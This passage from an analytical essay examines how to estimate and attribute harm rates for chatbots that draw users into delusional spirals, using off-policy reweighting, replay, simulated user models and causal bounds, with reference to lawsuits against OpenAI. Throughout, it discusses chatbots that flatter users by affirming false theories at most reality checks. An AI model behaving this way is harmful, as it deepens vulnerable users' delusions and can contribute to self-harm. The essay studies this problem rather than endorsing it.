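Because real people took part, the endpoint can be something that happened to them after the conversation, if someone recorded it. The method assumes that the new model will have the same kinds of users, and that they will react to the same words in the same way whichever model writes them.

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that the old model must sometimes have given every kind of reply the new one would give. If the old model never contradicted anyone, no weighting of its conversations can show how people react to being contradicted. When replies are compared by their exact wording, overlap is poor even between similar models. If the new model gives each of the 200 tokens in a recorded reply 80% of the probability that the old one did, the ratio for that reply is 0.8^200, or about 4 in 10^20.

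Researchers can group replies into kinds, such as reassuring and sceptical, but then they must assume that the wording within each kind makes no difference. They also need to know how likely the old model was to produce each kind. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) notes that these probabilities are often unknown. OpenAI could calculate them for its own models, but an outsider would usually have to estimate them.

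Ozolcer and Bae also had to estimate them in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025). Seven students used a health-coaching chatbot and rated 280 of its replies. The analysis looked at which tool the chatbot used, if any, and whether it answered briefly or in detail. Always using a tool gave the best average result, but users with little health knowledge and high confidence did worse with it. An average trajectory rate could likewise fall while the rate for a vulnerable group rises. Seven people are too few to establish either result. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated one turn at a time and explicitly don't claim an unbiased figure for whole conversations.

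### Why long conversations defeat reweighting

Whole conversations are difficult because the weight is a product of many ratios. After many replies, most weights are close to zero and a few are enormous, so the estimate depends on a handful of conversations. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight (the second moment) measures how uneven the weights are. The effective sample size is roughly

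n / E[w²],

where n is the number of logged conversations. If each turn of the chatbot multiplies the second moment by 1.1, then after 100 of them the effective sample has shrunk by a factor of 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A million logged conversations would be worth about 73. After 300 replies, even a trillion conversations would be worth less than one.

Two models can produce a factor of 1.1 without being very different. If the old model reassures the user 60% of the time and the new one 45%, the factor is 0.45²/0.6 + 0.55²/0.4, or about 1.09. In the example with 80% and 40%, it is exactly 2.

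*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the amount of data needed can grow as fast as 2^H, where H is the number of decisions. It names dialogue systems, which involve dozens of responses, as a case where this is a serious limitation. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reports that, under some additional assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with length.

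A common refinement weights what happens at each step only by the ratios up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that this doesn't always reduce the variance. The refinement would help little here, because an endpoint late in the conversation is still weighted by nearly all the ratios. Ozolcer and Bae capped their weights at 50, which keeps a few conversations from dominating the estimate but biases it.

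*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) avoids multiplying the ratios over the whole history by estimating how often each state occurs at each step. This works if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. In a chat, the model rereads the earlier messages and the person remembers them, so only the whole history is sure to be a complete state. A researcher could summarise the history as a level of conviction from 0 to 100, but the method would then depend on a user model again, because it would assume that nothing else about the conversation affects the user's next message.

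Reweighting is more promising when the two models differ at only a few points. Guo and colleagues show that decisions both systems make in the same way drop out of the weight. Suppose a company changes only how its chatbot answers reality checks, and a typical conversation contains five. If each one shrinks the effective sample by a factor of 1.1, all five shrink it by a factor of only 1.6. OpenAI could use its logs to test such a change if the old version sometimes gave the new kind of answer and the changed answers don't alter how the model writes its other replies.

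Brooks's transcript alone isn't enough to estimate a rate. With only one conversation, which reached the endpoint, the estimate is that conversation's weight. For the original model the weight is 1, so the estimated rate is 100%, but this reflects only that somebody chose a conversation that ended badly. If another model was 90% as likely as the original to give each of 200 recorded replies, the estimate is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. That figure measures only how likely the other model is, relative to the original, to give exactly the same replies. Adding the transcripts of other known victims wouldn't help, because they too would be in the sample only because they came to harm, and the method also needs conversations that ended well.

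### Thousands of messages from a few people

Even a large collection of logs can contain much less information than its size suggests. DelusionEval uses 12,591 messages, but they come from 18 people. Messages from one person resemble each other, because they share a history, a way of writing and often a single delusion. If each person contributes m messages, and ρ is the correlation between two messages from the same person, then N messages are worth about

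N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With about 700 messages each and a correlation of 0.1, the 12,591 are worth about 178. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 36. Collecting more messages from the same people hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.1 the total can never exceed 18/0.1 = 180. For an outcome that happens at most once per person, such as a suicide, 18 people are 18 observations however much they wrote.

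Moore and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the uncertainty of their main comparisons. They repeatedly drew a new sample of people, then a new sample of conversations from each person, and recalculated the result. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 34.7 points more often than GPT-5.4, with a 95% interval from 27.7 to 41.6, based on 16 people. GPT-4o also helped users to do harm 6.2 points more often, with an interval from 0 to 15.2, but this comparison involved only eight people.

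Simulations have a similar limit. Ten thousand runs with one simulated Brooks can determine the rate for that user model very precisely, but they don't measure how much real people differ from it. To estimate a rate for a population, an investigator needs many user models, in proportions that match the real population.

### Judge errors over 300 replies

Judge errors that hardly matter for single replies can make a trajectory rate far too high. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and that a conversation counts as harmful if the judge flags any reply in it. If the errors are independent, a conversation of 300 harmless replies has a 95% chance of counting as harmful. A judge that keeps making the same mistake about the same user would wrongly flag fewer conversations, but still far too many. Missed harmful replies don't offset these false flags, since a judge that catches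 80% of harmful replies will almost never miss all five in a conversation that contains five.

In principle the investigator can correct for the errors. If f is the share of harmless conversations that the judge flags, s the share of harmful ones, and q the share of all conversations, then

R = (q − f) / (s − f).

With f at 95% and s near 100%, the denominator is only 0.05. The corrected rate is 20% if the judge flags 96% of the conversations and 40% if it flags 97%. Chance alone could easily cause that one-point difference in the share flagged.

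To keep false alarms below 5% of harmless conversations, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one harmless reply in 5,800. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 17,500 replies as harmless and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

It takes less work to use a stricter rule, such as counting a conversation as harmful only when the judge flags at least ten replies. The judge with the 1% error rate would then wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 1,000. But the rule would usually miss a conversation with one or two disastrous replies, such as instructions for suicide. People should read every reply that the judge flags for something that serious, however few replies it flags in total.

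The judge can also score the conversation as a whole. Weilnhammer and colleagues had their judge score both single exchanges and whole conversations, and a conversation's average score per exchange correlated at 0.87 with its overall score. This suggests that the two scores largely agree in conversations of about eight exchanges. The correlation doesn't show whether a judge would still notice a harmful passage in the middle of 300 replies.

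## Whether such a rate says anything about a particular incident

Suppose an investigator has solved these problems and can state R exactly for one user model. A court or a family will still ask what that number has to do with the one conversation that took place. A sceptic can argue that the incident has no rate of its own:

1. A rate presupposes a set-up that someone can repeat.
2. In a conversation, the set-up includes the user.
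3. Nobody knows how this user would have answered replies he never received.
4. User models that fit the evidence equally well give different rates.
5. Therefore the incident has no single trajectory rate.

### Testing the premises

People give useful probabilities for events that nobody can repeat. To forecast tomorrow's rain, a weather service can run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points and count how often it rains. An investigator can do the same with a conversation. "If the user reacts to candour as described here, 19 of 100 conversations reach the endpoint" is a definite claim, and anyone with the same software can check it. A rate that depends on a stated user model can therefore still be informative, for example to a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot. However, forecasters can also check whether it rained on about 30% of the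 days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Nobody has a comparable record for delusional spirals, so the rate applies to the incident only to the extent that the user model is accurate.

In some other AI incidents, the set-up does not include a user. *ReplayRCA* (2026) concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. After a failed task, its software resets the environment to its exact state before a chosen step, executes a different action there and lets the agent regenerate every later step. It repeats this several times and counts how often the agent now completes the task. This gives a rate for that particular failure without guessing how a person would respond. An investigator replaying Allan Brooks's conversation with a chatbot would have to make that guess, because only the model can be reset.

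Even with a chatbot, the investigator may not need to know how the user would have reacted. If the question is whether the chatbot behaved acceptably, fixed-history replay can answer it at each point of the real conversation, where the user's messages are recorded. Moore and colleagues similarly argue that any safe chatbot must perform well on the DelusionEval histories because they are real people's chats. Brooks's lawyers also rely on the chatbot's conduct when they cite the share of its replies that Adler's classifiers flagged. For many practical purposes, judging conduct is the best answer to the sceptic, but it leaves the trajectory rate unknown.

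Brooks's reactions to doubt from other people are some evidence of how he would have answered, although a simulator fitted to one person can't settle the matter. Even better evidence might not produce a single rate, because the probability depends on how we describe him. If we could specify everything about him at the moment he read a reply, including how he had slept and what his brother had just said, perhaps only one answer would be possible, with a probability of 100%. If we describe him only as a middle-aged man with a theory about numbers, the probability is an average over a large and varied group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It affects every probability about a person, including a doctor's estimate that a patient has an 80% chance of surviving five years. Such estimates are still useful to people who know which group they describe.

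The last premise fails when very different user models give nearly the same rate, because the investigator then doesn't have to choose between them. In one situation they must agree. Take two user models that react identically to reassurance and differ only in how they react to candour. Until the first candid reply, simulated conversations have the same probabilities under both. The two rates can therefore differ by no more than the chance that a conversation contains a candid reply. If a conversation has 50 reality checks and the chatbot reassures the user 99.9% of the time, that chance is

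1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%.

If the chatbot reassures him 98% of the time, the chance is 64%, and the user model can make a very large difference. So the trajectory rate is easiest to establish for a chatbot that almost never answers well.

Different simulated users are less likely to produce the same result when a chatbot's behaviour varies. In the tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, scores varied with the simulated user's condition, and what the user wanted from the chatbot mattered more for some conditions than for others. The scores rate replies and don't measure how often harm occurs, but they make it unlikely that all reasonable choices of user would give the same result.

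An investigator could instead calculate an average rate, weighting each user model by its plausibility. The weights must come from other evidence about the person or from the investigator's own opinion because, by Bayes' rule, reading the transcript doesn't change the relative plausibility of models that give it the same probability.

The sceptic's conclusion therefore usually holds, but its scope is limited, because an incident with no single rate can still have a range of rates that rules out some claims.

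### Three users with one transcript

Three invented users, Clara, David and Emma, each ask a chatbot 50 times whether their theory is sound. The chatbot reassures them every time, and all three reach the endpoint with identical transcripts. They differ in how they would have reacted to candour:

- Clara would have spiralled with any chatbot, because she takes every reply as confirmation.
- David leaves after the first candid reply.
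- Emma keeps asking until a reply agrees with her, and one agreement in 50 is enough for her to reach the endpoint.

The table gives their trajectory rates with three chatbots, assuming that the answers to the 50 checks are independent.

| | Chatbot reassures at 98% of checks | At 10% of checks | At 0.1% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| David | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Emma | 100% | 99% | 5% |

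With the most flattering chatbot, the same transcript is compatible with a rate of 36% or 100%, as the sceptic predicts. An investigator can still use the table to decide what to look for. Signs of illness before the person used a chatbot would point towards Clara, a habit of ending chats after mild criticism towards David, and a habit of putting the same question to several chatbots towards Emma.

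The example also shows a danger in relying on agreement between user models. Two models can give the same rate of harm with one chatbot but very different estimates of how often a better chatbot would have prevented it. With that chatbot, the rate is 100% under both Clara and Emma, so an investigator who considered only those two might think the choice between them doesn't matter. But the most careful chatbot would have kept Emma from the endpoint 95% of the time and Clara never.

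A chatbot that endorses a false theory at 98% of checks is behaving badly, whichever of the three users it is talking to. That verdict may be enough for a regulator deciding whether a product is fit for sale. But David's family can't learn from it that candour would have saved him, nor can Clara's family learn that it would not have saved her.

Emma's case shows why an investigator should test a different chatbot as well as a single different reply. After one candid answer she would ask again, and even a chatbot that is candid nine times out of ten would almost always eventually give her an answer that isn't candid.

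The table also assumes that leaving the chat ends the danger. Nicholls and colleagues warn that a user who feels dismissed may stop looking for help or turn to another system more likely to validate the delusion. If David switched systems, the simulation would count his conversation as harmless while he continued elsewhere. Brooks took his theory to a second chatbot, though in his case the outcome was good.

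Real people are unlikely to fit any of these types exactly. Nicholls and colleagues note that reported cases include people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders and people with no psychiatric history. They suggest that a chatbot that mainly confirms a user's beliefs may be most dangerous to people already prone to delusions, while one that adds its own delusional ideas might also draw in people without the usual risk factors. If so, whether someone resembles Clara may depend partly on the chatbot.

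### How often harm occurs and whether the chatbot caused it

A rate measures how often the endpoint occurs with a given chatbot. Whether the chatbot caused the harm also depends on what would have happened without it, or with a different one. The investigator therefore needs two rates under the same user model, R₁ with the original chatbot and R₀ with a comparison chatbot.

Suppose that R₁ is 46% and R₀ is 40%. Of every 100 users, 46 reach the endpoint with the original chatbot. At most 40 of those 46 could also have reached it with the comparison chatbot, so for at least six the original made the difference. That is 13% of the 46. It could also be all of them, if the 40 users whom the comparison chatbot harms are entirely different people. In general, if C is the probability that a user who reached the endpoint would have avoided it with the comparison chatbot, then

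max(0, (R₁ − R₀) / R₁) ≤ C ≤ min(1, (1 − R₀) / R₁).

A high trajectory rate therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. If 90% of users reach the endpoint with either chatbot, C lies between 0 and 11%, so the choice of chatbot probably made no difference to any particular victim, and Clara is the extreme case of this.

A low rate doesn't rule out the chatbot as the cause either. If 1% of users reach the endpoint with the original chatbot and none do with the comparison chatbot, C is 100%, meaning that every case of harm would have been avoided with the comparison chatbot. Similarly, if a drug kills one patient in 10,000 through a reaction that nothing else produces, it caused that patient's death even though it is safe for nearly everyone.

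Legal causation differs slightly from C. California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a substantial factor need not be the only cause. A chatbot could arguably meet that test even if the user would have come to harm in some other way. The bounds on C are only part of the evidence for a court to consider.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) compared recreations of harmful incidents involving AI agents with matched control sessions. Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions and in at most 1% of the controls. Without the controls, a reader couldn't have known whether the incident's circumstances mattered or the agents caused harm about as often in any session. The researchers also reran 15 of the replications 30 times each with one model. Those that had caused harm did so again, the others again caused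 none, and the controls produced no harm in 600 sessions.

These sessions were short, with a median of 3 to 12 turns depending on the model, and they measured harm done by software. For a chatbot incident, the closest equivalent is letting the same simulated user talk to a more careful chatbot. This can test whether a better product would have helped, but not whether the person would have become ill without any chatbot, because a simulated user exists only in a conversation. A replay cannot reproduce the months that Brooks or Adam Raine might have spent offline.

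### Transcripts and replays as evidence

The missing comparison matters because the defence is likely to rely on it. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson predicts that companies will first argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. He compares the problem to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis or people who are becoming psychotic use more cannabis. Because there is little research to draw on, he expects the experts on each side to argue about cause case by case.

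According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that a full reading of Adam Raine's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. His parents' lawyers draw the opposite conclusion from the same chats.

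Neither reading can settle the question of cause. The referrals are evidence about ChatGPT's conduct, and a fair assessment has to consider them alongside the harmful replies the family alleges. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. But they could also have made him more vulnerable to bad replies, so they don't show that ChatGPT made no difference.

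In another case, the claim about cause rests on evidence about the person. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the account of parents whose son died by suicide in April 2026. They say that a police investigation found no history of mental illness, family conflict or instability, and identified prolonged philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. Ruling out other explanations addresses the defence that Simpson describes, which a replay can't do. Some uncertainty remains, since a teenager can hide an illness from his family and the account comes from one side of a lawsuit.

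Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that their framework is for auditing models, "not individual-level risk prediction", and that their simulated users are not calibrated digital twins of real patients. One member of the team works for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and has an interest in such limits, but the warning follows from the design, because 30 general profiles can't represent a particular patient. Nicholls and colleagues say it is not yet possible to separate cases that chatbots caused from those they made worse or merely coincided with.

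Replays may still be useful in the lawsuits. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Brooks's suit among several against OpenAI in a coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law, which supports the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o and that the court found common questions of law and fact. How GPT-4o responded to long histories could be one such question, and a single set of replays could provide evidence for many of the cases. But the parties would have to argue separately, for Brooks and every other plaintiff, how that user would have reacted to different replies.

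Courts can also obtain the records a replay requires. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a separate suit by a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers. A similar order could cover the original model version and system prompt. No court appears to have ruled yet on how much weight a replay deserves. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the San Francisco court has yet to decide even the broader question of whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

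### An invented investigation

Suppose a man called Frank has a 400-turn conversation with a chatbot, with 200 messages from each side. He comes to believe he has designed a machine that produces free energy, and near the end he writes that he has quit his job to build it. The investigator uses that message as the endpoint.

The investigator resamples the chatbot's replies at turn 60, when Frank first asks whether he is fooling himself, and at turn 300, when he asks again shortly before deciding to resign. The investigator chooses them by Frank's questions, so the selection doesn't favour bad replies. In the original conversation, the chatbot affirmed the delusion both times. When the model is given the same histories again, it affirms the delusion in 12 of 100 new replies at turn 60 and in 88 of 100 at turn 300.

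The investigator then simulates the whole conversation from Frank's opening message under three user models. The first simulates a persuadable user who drops the theory after most candid replies, the second an undecided user who drops it after about half of them, and the third a persistent user who usually asks again until the chatbot agrees. All three models predict Frank's held-out messages equally well because he received almost no candid replies. The simulated conversations reach the endpoint in 4, 19 and 46 of 100 runs, respectively.

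These numbers support the following finding, with 95% intervals by Wilson's formula:

The tested model affirmed the delusion in 12% of new replies (interval 7–20%) when given the recorded history before turn 60, and in 88% (80–93%) when given the history before turn 300. In simulations from the opening message, the simulated user wrote that he had resigned in 4% of conversations (2–10%) under the persuadable user model, 19% (13–28%) under the undecided one and 46% (37–56%) under the persistent one. Nothing in the transcript favors one of these user models, so we do not give a single rate for this user. These tests do not establish whether the chatbot caused his resignation.

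The finding must also state the conditions under which it holds:

- the model version, system prompt, memories and temperature, and any of these that the investigator had to guess
- how much of the history the model received at turn 300
- why the investigator chose turns 60 and 300
- the judge's rule for "affirms the delusion" and its error rates
- the 400-turn limit, and the rule for conversations that end early
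- what each user model assumes, and how well it predicted the held-out messages
- what the simulation leaves out, such as Frank's talks with colleagues and family

The result at turn 60 is useful even without a user model. If the replay is faithful, the chatbot could easily have given a better answer, as it did in 88 of 100 tries. The recorded affirmation was unusual for that history, whereas the one at turn 300 was typical. The 76-point rise in the rate of affirmation is too large to be chance, but to tell whether the history caused it, the investigator would have to ask the same question in the same words after both histories.

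The result at turn 60 also helps explain why the three trajectory rates are so far apart. Simulated conversations often contain candid replies early on, but what happens next differs between user models. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not remove this difference, and a fourth defensible user model might give a rate below 4% or above 46%.

The plain average, 23%, assumes that the three models are equally plausible, so it isn't a rate for Frank either. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the persuadable model, give an average of 17%, and reversing them gives about 30%. An investigator who wants to report an average should publish the weights and the evidence for them.

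Reporting only that the harm "reproduced" would hide the differences in rate. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* counts a replication as reproducing for a model if at least one incident session causes harm. By that rule, Frank's resignation reproduces under all three user models, even though the rate is 4% under one and 46% under another.

The 88% rate measures how often the chatbot affirms the delusion after the 299 messages that precede turn 300 in the record. Most simulated conversations may never reach a similar point, and affirming the delusion is a different event from Frank's resignation. The rate therefore would not support a claim by Frank's lawyers that "there was an 88% chance that this conversation would end in harm."

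The company could not conclude that the chatbot probably did not cause the harm just because the harm occurred in fewer than half of the simulated conversations under every user model. Those rates measure how often the harm occurs. To examine cause, the investigator would have to run the same user models with a more careful chatbot. If large tests confirmed the original rates and found rates of 1%, 3% and 40% for the careful chatbot, the investigator could calculate the lower bound on C for each user model.

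| User model | Original chatbot | Careful chatbot | Share of harmed users who would have avoided harm with the careful chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 4% | 1% | At least 75% |
| Undecided | 19% | 3% | At least 84% |
| Persistent | 46% | 40% | At least 13% |

The evidence against the original chatbot is much stronger under the persuadable model, where harm is rarest, than under the persistent model, where harm is most common. The row that applies to Frank depends on how he reacted when people disagreed with him.
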